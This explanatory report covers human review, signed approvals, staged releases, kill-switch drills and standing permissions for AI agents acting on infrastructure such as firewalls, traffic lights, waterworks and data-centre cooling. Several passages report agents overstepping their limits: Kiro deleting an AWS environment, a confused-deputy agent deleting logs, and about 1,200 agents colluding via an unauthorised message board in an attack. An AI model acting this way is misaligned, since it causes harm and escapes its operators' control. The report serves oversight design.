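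When reviewers must give a reason for their decision, it should include a fact they can get only by opening the change. A reviewer can write "Looks fine" without reading anything. If the form for the firewall rule requires the number of addresses that will gain access, a reviewer who expected one address will see that the rule covers a whole range. The answer also helps show that a person made a real decision.

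A limit on volume should come first, because every other remedy needs time. If two reviewers spend 12 minutes on each proposal, the limit is 50 proposals a day, and the AI tool should stop submitting when it reaches that number. Requesters then have to decide which changes matter. They may also bundle unrelated changes into one proposal, so the limit should count each change separately. A standing permission can let some low-risk changes bypass the queue.

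These preferences are based more on reasoning than on measured results, so an operator needs to find out whether a remedy works with its staff.

### Testing reviewers with planted faults

In a planted-fault test, someone slips a proposal with a known fault into the normal queue and records whether the reviewer catches it. The faulty chlorine program would be a good proposal to plant, as would the first drafts of the firewall rule or the green times.

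The mathematics is short. If a reviewer catches each fault with probability *p*, the chance of catching *n* in a row is *pⁿ*. For a reviewer who catches exactly 90%:

- 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052, so they would catch 28 in a row about 5.2% of the time.
- 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047, so they would catch 29 in a row about 4.7% of the time.

A reviewer with a true detection rate of 90% would have less than a 5% chance of making 29 catches in a row, and a weaker reviewer would have an even smaller chance. A run of 29 catches therefore supports a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. The 95% describes how reliable the method is, and an operator should not read it as a 95% chance that this particular reviewer has a rate that high.

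The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The planted faults are a fair sample of the faults that matter. Twenty-nine obvious mistakes would show only that reviewers catch obvious mistakes.
- Each fault has the same chance of being caught, and catching one doesn't help with the next.
- Reviewers cannot tell which proposals are planted, and their workload is normal. If the operator plants all 29 in one afternoon, people will soon start looking for them.
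- The operator fixes the number of faults in advance and counts every miss. It cannot start again after a miss and report only the successful run.

An operator that allows one miss needs 46 planted faults to reach the same conclusion. To support a catch rate of 99% with no misses, it needs 299. Exposing poor reviewing takes far fewer faults. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of them, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, has less than a 2% chance of catching both of the first two.

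Planting one fault a day among 120 proposals would take 29 working days and a little under six hours of reviewing in total. The operator can spread the faults across a team, but the result then describes the whole team and could hide one member who misses many of them. Reviewers also need to know that these tests happen and that they are meant to fix the process. If a miss costs someone a bonus, reviewers will focus on spotting the planted proposals.

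A planted fault must never reach a live system. The release software should keep a hidden list of planted faults and block every one, even if a reviewer approves it. Staff should test this block before planting the first fault. Neither the reviewers nor the AI that drafts the real changes should write the faults.

### Can people keep reviewing everything?

US officials disagreed about whether a human must always be involved at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, according to the government technology news outlet MeriTalk (2026). Ajay Phogat, senior advisor to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies can keep someone involved at every step after cutbacks and with limited contract support. He would let tools do the work and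 report back, with restricted access rights and continuous monitoring.

Rojas does not trust the tools much more than Phogat does. He said current models aren't mature enough for him to give an agent his own privileges unless the agency has strong safeguards around it. Felipe Fernandez of the security supplier Fortinet Federal wanted controls outside the model and a way for staff to stop an agent, because "you can't expect the model to protect itself". The disagreement is over whether a person has to act before each change takes effect.

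In MeriTalk's account, neither official cited any measurements. Rojas's point about staffing is largely arithmetic, since two people cannot properly review 120 proposals a day. Anthropic's test also supports him, with the caveats above, because it suggests that a person can be in the loop and still miss most of the dangers. The pressure will grow if organisations deploy thousands of agents, as predicted in TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026).

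Seattle and Manchester offer some support for Phogat's side, because engineers there reversed or ignored suggestions for reasons that Google's software did not take into account. TenneT's operators also use knowledge of the weather, maintenance and electricity prices that GridOptions may lack. These cases show that human review can add something, but they involve few proposals and experienced staff, so they don't show that it can keep up with high volumes.

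Rojas's alternative also needs people to read what the monitoring tools report, and a person who stops reading approval requests may stop reading those reports too. Monitoring finds a bad change only after it has taken effect, which may be too late to protect patient data or drinking water.

Phogat is right about changes that could do lasting harm, even if that means an agency has to accept fewer of them. For changes that staff can fully reverse, Rojas's approach is reasonable, provided the agency has tested its monitoring as carefully as it would test a reviewer. The agency can run this test on a copy of the system by planting the same faults for reviewers and the monitoring to find, then comparing how many each catches and how much damage the faults caught late would have done.

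## Carrying out an approved change

A reviewer's approval is useful only if the operator releases the version the reviewer read. Several days can pass between approval and release, and in that time a colleague may tidy the code, an AI agent may adjust a setting, or someone may alter the live system so that the approved change has a different effect.

### Tying an approval to one version

The change file already contains a digital fingerprint of the new version. When the approver accepts the change, software should store that fingerprint in an approval record, along with the system the change is for, the version it will replace and the date the approval expires. The approver signs the record with a digital key that neither the requester nor the AI can use. The release software then takes these steps:

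1. Calculate the fingerprint of the version waiting for release, and stop if it differs from the signed one.
2. Check that the approval has not expired.
3. Check that the live system still has the version the testers started from.
4. Apply the change, read the settings back from the live system and compare them with the approved ones.

The starting version is easy to forget. Many firewalls work down a list of rules and apply the first one that matches. If someone has moved another rule since the tests, the approved rule for the health database may do nothing, or may let in traffic that an earlier rule used to block. Reading the settings back catches a different problem, such as a PLC that accepted the new program but kept its old limit.

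Most approvals can reasonably stay valid for five working days, but some should expire sooner. For example, approval to use traffic-light green times that an AI calculated from term-time traffic should expire before the school holidays.

Any edit to an approved change alters its fingerprint, which cancels the approval. The approver then has to decide again, but may need to read only what was edited. Combining two approved changes also counts as an edit, because nobody has tested them together.

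A fingerprint covers only what is in the file. If a script downloads the latest version of a component when it runs, the script can match its fingerprint and still install something nobody has reviewed. The file should therefore contain the exact component. An instruction such as "get the nightly report working" has a similar weakness, because the agent chooses its commands after the approval. It is safer to have the agent write out the commands for approval, then have ordinary release software run them. That software does the same thing every time, and carrying out an approved change needs no further judgement from an AI.

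### Separate accounts and narrow permissions

Withholding access to the live system protects it even if an agent ignores an instruction to leave it alone, provided the access controls have no gaps. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA advised designing controls on the assumption that advanced agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They wrote mainly for organisations that train and evaluate such agents, but an operator can use the same assumption.

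Separate accounts keep the proposer of a change apart from its approver:

| Account | Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting agent | Read a copy of the configuration and write drafts | Reach the live system or sign approvals |
| Approver (a person) | Read the change file, then sign or refuse | Edit the change |
| Release software | Apply a signed version to the named system | Draft, edit or sign |

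This separation fails if one administrator can log in to all three accounts. It also fails if the person who asked the AI for the change signs the approval, because that person is the proposer even though the AI wrote every line.

Permissions should cover only the approved change. For the safer firewall rule, the release software could receive a credential (the digital equivalent of a key) that lets it add one rule to one firewall between 22:00 and 22:30. The credential would not let it delete rules or create accounts, so a mistake could do little damage elsewhere.

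NIST published ten design principles for AI agent identities on 27 October. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity that investigators can trace to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, so an operator should ask a supplier which ones its product meets.

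### The guidance from six cyber agencies

The most detailed official advice on running agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. The directorate wrote it with CISA, the NSA and the national cyber-security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance tells organisations to use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give it broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests considering alternatives, such as dropping a low-value process.

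The guidance then calls for human approval before any high-impact action, even by an agent limited to low-risk tasks, because such an agent can drift into high-impact ones. In an invented example from the guidance, a user outside the IT team asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because it has broad write access and nobody checks whether that user is entitled to have logs deleted. Security specialists call an agent misused in this way a confused deputy.

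System designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. The agencies' examples are system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records. A request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it.

The guidance also gives technical rules for agents' identities. Each agent should have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register, and systems should refuse any unregistered agent. Credentials should expire when the job ends. Systems should check permission at every request, because an agent checked only at start-up can keep access that someone has since withdrawn. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and authorised commands should carry a digital signature, which fits the signed approval record above.

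The agencies' weakest recommendation is to accept approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake, as the AI-written program and AI-written checks did in the factory simulation. Using several agents can help catch errors, but an operator should not count their agreement as the independent approval that tier 2 requires.

None of the four example changes is low-risk, non-sensitive work. Even in their safer versions, three are in tier 3, and the firewall rule concerns health data. An operator that follows the guidance could let AI advise on them or draft them, but would not let an agent carry them out. The guidance is not binding, and the UAE, which wants AI to introduce improvements in real time, did not help write it.

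### The AWS outage and the disputed sign-off rule

Permissions were also central to a dispute about an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In December 2025, AWS engineers used Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, to make some changes. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption that mainly affected China, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

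Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. It also said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption, and called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon described the interruption as brief but didn't give its duration or mention the deletion in its published reply.

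The two accounts are compatible on the main point. An engineer had broader permissions than expected, and the agent used them to delete the environment. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But the agent's part still matters, because an engineer might well have hesitated before deleting a live environment to fix a smaller problem.

Amazon told The Stack that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting. A summary by the news aggregator Briefly adds that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off its changes but had its operator's permissions on this occasion. If so, the approval step depended on how staff had set up the tool and the engineer's role. An operator should build that step into the live system, so that no credential works without a signed approval, whichever tool uses the credential. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory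 for access to production systems. The Stack notes that Amazon did not define "peer" or say whether the rule covers access by agents.

A second dispute followed in March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. The Financial Times reported on an internal email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* said that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Amazon's position that these engineers do not need such a sign-off, and Amazon published a correction calling reports of new approval requirements false. The reports therefore do not establish the rule as Amazon's practice.

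Particle News, another aggregator, instead describes a temporary rule requiring two people to review code changes, as part of a reset covering about 335 critical systems. The rule would apply whether or not an engineer had used AI, which may explain part of the confusion.

Amazon's correction also shows why a sign-off rule for AI-written code would not be enough. The company said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, a mistake the rule would have missed.

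### Releasing to 4,000 controllers in stages

A staged release applies a change to a small part of a system and extends it to more of the system only if checks pass. The safer version of the green times needs every signal controller to enforce minimum crossing times. Suppose a region wants to install software that does this on all 4,000 of its roadside controllers, and a fault in the software will disable 2% of them, or 80.

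If staff choose the first controllers at random, each has a 98% chance of being sound. The chance that a stage of *n* controllers includes no faulty ones is about 0.98ⁿ.

| Size of first stage | Faulty controllers expected | Chance of missing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 150 | 3 | 5% |
| 400 | 8 | 0.03% |

A first stage of 40 controllers misses the fault almost half the time, so a clean result is only weak evidence that the software is safe to install on the other 3,960. A stage of 400 almost never misses it, but if the software disabled every controller, starting with 400 would put 400 junctions out of action. The region should therefore start with 40 to limit the damage from a common fault, continue with 400 to find a rarer one, and then update the rest in batches.

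The calculation assumes that staff choose junctions at random, which they rarely do. They may pick the 40 junctions whose timings they are changing anyway, or those nearest the depot. If all 80 faulty controllers are an older model that neither stage includes, staff will learn nothing about them even from 400 clean results. Each stage should include every model and software version in use.

Staff also have to watch for long enough. If a faulty controller has only a 50% chance of failing during the watch, staff will miss the fault 67% of the time with a stage of 40 controllers and about 2% of the time with a stage of 400. Even with a stage of 400, they can miss a very rare fault. If only four of the 4,000 controllers have the fault, the stage will include none of them about two times in three, so staff need to keep watching after the last batch.

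Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* describes a trial in which Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone use AI to turn contract terms into rules for network access, then roll the rules out in a controlled way. Before a rule goes live, it also goes through a dry run and tests with conflicting or incomplete data, and a person approves any high-risk identity change. The trial is a proof of concept, so it does not yet show how well these steps work across a national network.

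### Deciding when to stop

A stop condition is a result that halts the release. The operator should write these conditions into the change file before the first stage, for the same reason it sets a test's pass mark in advance.

Some controllers fail for reasons unrelated to the update, which makes it harder to choose how many failures should halt a release. If one controller in 1,000 stops working on a normal day, a stage of 400 has a 33% chance of at least one unrelated failure that day (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰). Halting at the first failure would therefore interrupt about a third of good releases. If staff wait for three failures in a day, they will halt fewer than 1% of good releases and miss a fault that stops 2% of controllers only about 1% of the time.

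That tolerance suits failures that are a nuisance. Where one failure could injure someone, one is enough to stop. Conditions for the safer versions of the four example changes might be:

| Change | First stage | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits rule | 200 flagged claimants | The software stops any payment by itself, or more than 10 flags turn out to be typing errors |
| Firewall rule | One nightly report | Any other address connects, or the report server can read more than the totals |
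| Green times | 4 of the 40 junctions, for one morning peak | Any crossing time falls below the minimum, or a queue reaches a fire-station exit |
| Chlorine limit | One dosing line, through one storm | The dose exceeds 1.5 milligrams per litre while the sensors disagree, or a water sample fails |

Separate software, not the AI that proposed the change, should watch for these conditions and pause the release. Missing data should also pause it, because a controller that sends no reports may have failed. After a pause, the person who approved the change decides whether to resume.

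### Rolling back, and changes nobody can undo

A rollback that worked on a test bench can still fail on a system that has run the new version for a day, for example because the new software has converted stored settings into a format the old software can't read. After the first 40 controllers have run the new version overnight, staff could quickly test the rollback by returning ten of them to the old version, confirming that they work, and updating them again.

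The tools for a rollback must not depend on anything the change could break. At Rogers, the repair network failed along with the network it was meant to repair. An agent's account should also not be able to delete backups, because an agent that wrongly deletes an environment could then delete the backups needed to rebuild it.

*Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) points out that restoring an agent or a system does not undo the changes it has already made to records and transactions. The paper reports a study of 25 technology and security leaders, 11 of whom acknowledged gaps in their ability to reconstruct what agents had done across their systems. Staff need that reconstruction to list the people to repay and the records to correct.

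Some effects are permanent, so the operator has to control the moment just before they occur. It can often separate the reversible steps from the one that is not:

- **Disable before deleting.** Staff switch off an old database for 30 days and delete it only if nobody has needed it.
- **Hold the output.** The benefits agency keeps the caseworkers' letters for a day before posting them, so that someone can check a sample.
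- **Ask again at the last step.** A person gives a separate approval immediately before the deletion, payment or discharge, after seeing the results so far.
- **Limit the first dose of harm.** The waterworks keeps the first treated water in a storage tank until a sample passes.

If no step can reverse a change, the release plan should state how the operator will find the people the change harms and what it will do for them. A plan to pay compensation doesn't make the change reversible, so it should not lower the tier.

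### Emergency changes

An emergency justifies a faster decision by fewer people, but its authority has to run out. This procedure keeps the tiers and approvers already described:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who declares an emergency? | The supervisor on duty, who records what harm waiting would cause. A tool's "urgent" label is not enough |
| Who can act? | The supervisor, with a colleague checking, can take any action on a list agreed in advance. Any other change needs the usual approver or deputy, by phone if necessary |
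| For how long? | Emergency access ends after four hours. The approver or deputy can renew it once |
| Within which limits? | Those the minister, council or board has set. Nobody can use emergency access to loosen a safety limit, silence an alarm, delete logs or widen an AI's permissions |
| When does the full review follow? | The approver reads the record by the end of the next working day. Staff finish the tier's normal tests and review within five working days |

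If a tier 4 review needs longer than five days, the independent reviewer decides by then whether the change can stay in place meanwhile.

The agreed list should contain actions that usually make a system safer, such as restoring the last known good version, cutting off an agent, blocking a connection or switching to manual control. A specialist has to examine each action in advance, because blocking a connection could cut off ambulance dispatch, and closing a waterworks' intake for too long could leave a hospital without water.

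Suppose a storm hits the waterworks at two in the morning and the chlorine sensors disagree. The supervisor can close the intake or dose by hand up to 1.5 milligrams per litre, but cannot raise the limit to 2.5, however high the AI's confidence that the water needs it, because that would remove the protection the engineers built against a faulty sensor. To go further, the supervisor has to phone the head of operations and a chemist. If they need to exceed the board's limits, only someone with the legal power to change those limits can approve it.

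Access should expire automatically, but the change should not be undone automatically. If staff have blocked a connection to stop an intruder, undoing the block after four hours would let the intruder back in. When access expires, the approver or deputy has to decide whether to keep the change or roll it back, and the next shift needs to know what they decided.

In an emergency, an AI can help diagnose the problem and draft a fix, using only the permissions it already had. Operators should track how many of their changes are made as emergencies. If one in five is, either the normal process is too slow or people are using the emergency route to avoid it.

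### Drills for stopping an agent

An operator that lets an agent act on a live system also needs to know that it can stop the agent. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a stand-down drill, which checks that an agent has lost its access and stopped all activity after staff tell it to stop. The agent's reply that it has stopped isn't proof, because the software that connects it to files and tools may still be working.

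Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes withdrawing permission halfway through a task. A drill based on his proposal could go like this:

1. Give a test agent several harmless changes to make on a copy of the system. Queue one for later, and have the agent pass another to a second agent.
2. Withdraw the first agent's access when half the changes are done.
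3. Check the records of the systems it was changing, instead of the agent's own dashboard. The queued change should not run, the second agent should stop, and every credential should fail.
4. Measure the time between the order and the last action.

Short delays matter because agents work fast. Suppose an agent makes ten changes a minute with a credential that lasts 15 minutes. If the system checks the credential's expiry time but not whether someone has cancelled it, the agent could make up to 150 changes after the order to stop. Checking permission at every request would prevent almost all of them.

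Stopping the agent also does not cancel the instructions it has already sent. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of a payment instruction that has already reached another system, where staff would have to find and cancel it. It reports advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines that run their models.

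Operators should test agents as a group if they will work together. Homeland Security Newswire reports that in the July attack on Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in the attack. These were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the numbers do not predict what a city's traffic agent will do, but a test with one agent would not have revealed this kind of cooperation.

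There is good reason to limit how many changes an agent can make before someone checks them, because even specialists need time to react. After the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during an evaluation on 28 July, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. The institute found no resulting harm outside the test. An agent making ten changes a minute could make 600 in an hour.

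Someone on every shift must have the authority to order that the AI's access be cut off. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether that person works for the supplier or the customer when AI is built into a business product. The operator should have its own way to cut off access, because its staff are responsible for the system and may be unable to reach the supplier at night.

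Few organisations seem to have practised responding to an incident involving AI or an agent. Only four of the 25 leaders in the study Faye reports had done so, though the sample is too small to show how common such drills are. SANS, a cyber-security training organisation, suggests two simple exercises: timing how long it takes to replace every credential, and picking a service account at random to see what it can reach.

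Staff should run the first drill before the agent gets any access to the live system, then repeat it every few months and whenever the agent gains a new tool or permission. US agencies advise confirming that the shutdown mechanisms and monitoring work before restarting any agents after a real incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

At least one drill a year should test whether staff can run the service without the AI. Staff who can't keep the water safe or the payments going by themselves will hesitate to stop the AI in a real emergency. If the agent keeps any access after the stop order, the operator should disconnect it from the live system until staff have found the cause and a repeat of the drill succeeds.

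## Letting a class of changes run without individual approval

Once an operator has shown that it can stop an AI agent, it can consider letting the agent make some changes without asking each time. This suits small decisions that recur too often for anyone to review properly, such as how fast to run the fans in a server room.

### What the permission contains

Suppose a government data centre wants an AI system to adjust the cooling in one server room. The figures below are illustrative, and the centre's engineers would have to work out their own.

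| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Class of changes | Fan speeds and valve openings on the ten cooling units in one room |
| Exclusions | Alarms, temperature limits and the AI's own access rights |
| Limits on each change | At most 5 percentage points every five minutes, and no fan below 40% of full speed |
| Limit on the total | No setting more than 20 points from its normal value |
| Limit on the result | The air reaching the servers stays below 25°C |
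| Fallback | The room's original controller, which follows fixed rules |
| Owner | The facilities manager, by name, with a deputy on every shift |
| Expiry | 90 days after signature |
| Withdrawal | A list of events that end the permission early |

Without the limit on the total, steps of 5 points could take a fan from full speed to 40% in an hour.

The owner reads the reports and can withdraw the permission at any time without asking anyone. Only the approver can renew it or widen its limits. If the owner changes jobs, the permission lapses until a successor signs it. When the permission expires, the fallback takes over and keeps the servers cool. Without a fallback, staff would have to renew the permission just to keep the service running, and nobody would look at the evidence again.

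The assessor should score the worst result that the limits allow, because a typical change will look harmless. A standing permission also extends the AI's access rights, so it starts in tier 3 even if each change under it would belong in tier 1.

### How a separate mechanism enforces the limits

Something other than the AI has to enforce the limits. In the server room, this could be a small program on a local controller, between the AI and the cooling units:

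1. The AI sends a new setting.
2. The local program refuses the setting if it falls outside the class, exceeds a limit or relies on old sensor readings. It passes any other setting to the equipment.
3. The program also watches the room through its own temperature sensors.
4. If the air reaches 25°C, or the AI stops communicating, the program hands control to the fallback and alerts staff.
5. The AI stays disconnected until a person reconnects it. Otherwise it could repeat whatever caused the handover.

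Control has to pass to the fallback before the room gets hot enough to put the servers at risk. If that happens at 27°C, the room warms by 0.5°C a minute and the fallback needs four minutes to reverse the rise, the temperature will climb another 2°C after the handover. The handover must therefore happen at 25°C or below. The fallback can waste electricity, but engineers must check that it can recover from any state the AI's limits allow.

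A limit on a setting is easier to enforce than a limit on a result. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI that ran the cooling plant at two sites under 59 limits on the settings it could choose and 24 on the results. The system could guarantee the limits on settings by discarding any setting outside them. To stay within the limits on results, it had to predict what each setting would do, and both the AI and the old controller sometimes broke those limits.

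Writing the limits was also difficult. Building managers could recognise a bad situation but struggled to list every rule in advance, and some combinations of rules left the AI with no permitted action. The local program needs a response for that case, and the obvious one is to hand control to the fallback.

Some developers instead penalise an AI during training for letting the temperature rise. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a system that first learned by imitation and then had its unsafe settings corrected before they reached the equipment. It broke temperature limits far less often than a system that relied on penalties. The correction works only if the AI cannot send settings to the equipment without it, and CISA lists bypassing safety processes as one of the risks of AI in industrial plants.

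### Google's data centres: from advice to direct control

Google's cooling systems are the best-known example of this change of role. From 2016, an AI system built with Google's AI laboratory DeepMind recommended settings, and data-centre managers decided whether to apply them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). DeepMind claimed the system cut the cooling bill by 40%.

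*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that by August 2018 the AI was directly controlling the cooling at several sites. Operators had complained that carrying out the AI's recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Their complaint is a good reason to want automation, but it is not evidence that automation is safe.

Every five minutes, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of different settings and discarded those it had low confidence in. It checked the rest against limits the operators had written. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen settings against its own limits before applying them. If the AI broke a limit, control passed automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also switch to the site's ordinary rules at any time.

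Gamble and Gao report that efficiency was 12% better at launch than before AI control, and about 30% better nine months later. They measured energy per unit of cooling against the sites' own history, so weather or new equipment could account for part of the gain. This figure is also not directly comparable with the earlier 40%, and Google had accepted smaller savings by restricting the AI to a narrow range of settings. Google planned to widen that range later, and under the procedure proposed here, each widening would need a new decision.

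Luo and colleagues ran a better comparison at a university campus and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Their system used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn the highest reward, here the lowest energy use. For three months at each site, the AI and the existing controller ran on alternate days. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used 9% less energy than the existing controller at one site and 13% less at the other.

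*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts these tests as evidence but notes that they are two field experiments, not a broad, lasting deployment. Everyone who wrote up the experiments worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane, the company that supplied the building controls.

### Yokogawa's chemical plant and later deployments

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber in Yokkaichi, Japan. Conventional automation had not kept the liquid level steady in one distillation column while using as much waste heat as possible, so operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. The company and its control supplier, Yokogawa, trained a reinforcement-learning system on a simulator built from plant data. For the next six months, operators reviewed the system's recommendations and entered the accepted ones by hand, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning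 in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article.

The AI then controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Fixed rules limited its settings, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (devices that block dangerous actions) stayed active. After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for most of a year. In March 2023, Yokogawa (2023) announced the AI's formal adoption and reported that controlling the column took 40% less steam than under manual operation. Control Global reports that by 2026 the system had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

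During the first 35 days, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not considered. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* presents this as early nervousness that later faded. But an operator worried about a distillation column should not have to find a manager before stopping the AI. A standing permission should state that anyone on duty can switch to the fallback, and that nobody will penalise them for switching unnecessarily.

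In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger deployment at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI agents control the removal of acid gases. The company introduced them in three phases and kept the safety functions of the existing control system.

The most detailed recent results come from *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which describes tests of an AI in a commercial data centre in China throughout 2024. The data centre first let the AI control only four of the 11 cooling units in a room, then six, then all of them. The AI ran for about 2,000 hours without breaking a safety or operating limit.

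| Deployment | Reported result | Compared with | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | About 30% better cooling efficiency | The sites' own history | DeepMind |
| University campus and mixed-use building | 9% and 13% less energy | Alternate days under the old controller | DeepMind, Google and Trane |
| ENEOS distillation column | 40% less steam | Manual control | Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials |
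| Chinese data centre | 14–21% less energy for the cooling units, relative to server use | Similar periods under the old controllers | Researchers, some employed by a company that helped fund the study |
| Fadhili gas plant | 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases), and about 5% less power | Not stated | Yokogawa, with evaluation still under way |

Every figure comes from an organisation that built, sold, funded or used the system, so none is an independent measurement, though the figures may still be correct. Zhan and colleagues presented their study at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, so outside reviewers examined the method, but they did not measure the electricity.

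In the Chinese trial, the AI saved energy mainly by slowing the fans while opening the cold-water valves slightly more. The reported saving covers the room's cooling units but not the plant that chills the water, which may have used slightly more electricity as a result. An operator should therefore measure the whole site's electricity use before accepting a supplier's estimate of savings.

### What a clean record proves

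Suppose an AI has made 300 comparable changes and none has caused harm. By the same calculation as for planted faults, we can be 95% confident that the harm rate is no more than about 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, approximates this upper bound as 3/*n* after *n* cases without harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical research guide, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30.

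At 20 changes a day, a 1% harm rate means one harmful change every five days on average. The true rate could be far lower, but 300 clean changes are too few to rule out a rate of 1%.

The 300 changes took 15 days, and five days is a third of that. The same relationship holds at any speed, so a clean run cannot rule out one harmful event per third of its length. An AI that makes 200 changes a day will reach 300 sooner, but the shorter record tells the operator less about how many days will pass before something goes wrong. Applied to the deployments above, and assuming that conditions stayed the same and nobody missed a failure:

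| Clean run | Harm it cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 35 days at ENEOS | Once every 12 days |
| 2,000 hours in the Chinese data centre | Once every four weeks of operation |
| Four years at ENEOS | Once every 16 months |

One harmful change in 300 raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Staff should find the cause before the AI continues, because the conditions that led to the harm may occur more often in the next 300 changes.

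"Comparable" is the hardest condition to meet. Three hundred changes on mild days are weak evidence of how the AI will perform in a heatwave, and Luo and colleagues found that their AI saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high. The changes also need the same model version, equipment and limits. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds two questions that apply here: how thoroughly did anyone look for harm, and for how long? If staff check only for alarms, a clean record may include changes that caused harm without setting one off.

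### Why cooling may qualify and chlorine does not

One harmful change every five days could be acceptable if it only raises cooling costs. Suppose the AI saves £1,000 of electricity a day and a bad setting wastes £2,000 before staff correct it. Even at this upper-bound rate of harmful changes, the AI saves £5,000 for every £2,000 wasted. The fallback keeps the servers safe, and staff can see the waste on the electricity bill within a month. This reasoning does not apply if the room hosts ambulance dispatch and the fallback shares a power supply with the AI, because overheating could then kill people.

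A chlorine overdose every five days would be intolerable, however much it saved on chemicals. The waterworks would need about 300 years of operation without an overdose to support a claim that overdoses happen at most once in 100 years on average. The important failures also come from rare combinations, such as a storm and a faulty sensor, which even a long record in ordinary weather would hardly test. Protection has to come from the fixed limit and the two independent sensors, which engineers can test directly. The AI can still advise on the dose, and it might also be allowed to schedule the pumps for cheaper hours if separate controls maintain pressure and storage.

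It is harder to decide whether changes to green times should run without individual approval. Permission to load any new plan at 40 junctions would be too broad. A city could consider a much narrower permission to move up to three seconds of green between two roads, with the signal controllers enforcing crossing times and keeping fire-station exits clear. The city should first trial those controls at every junction in the class.

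### Evidence for moving from advice to direct control

An AI's recommendations can look safer than they are when staff screen them first. Suppose staff reject 12 of 300 recommendations as dangerous and accept the other 288, which cause no harm. The record of changes is clean, but if the AI had controlled the system directly, those 12 changes would have gone ahead unless a limit stopped them. A recommendation that staff rejected or edited should count as a failure unless an engineer can show that the original version was harmless.

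Before granting direct control, the approver should ask for:

1. **A complete log of the advice**, including rejected recommendations, from a period that covers the hardest season or load. The six months at ENEOS are a useful precedent, not a universal minimum.
2. **A fair comparison** with the existing controller, such as alternating days, checked by someone who will not gain from the result.
3. **Tests of the enforcement.** Staff should send forbidden settings, disconnect sensors and cut the link to the AI, then confirm that the fallback takes over each time.
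4. **A first stage with limited control**, such as four of 11 cooling units. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally.

The approver should also ask whether the AI will experiment on the live system. Luo and colleagues' AI sometimes chose a setting partly because its effect was uncertain and trying it would reduce that uncertainty. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) warns that learning on the live system could break service requirements or let equipment overheat, so Meta trained its system on a simulator instead. If the permission allows experiments, it should set tighter limits for them than for ordinary changes.

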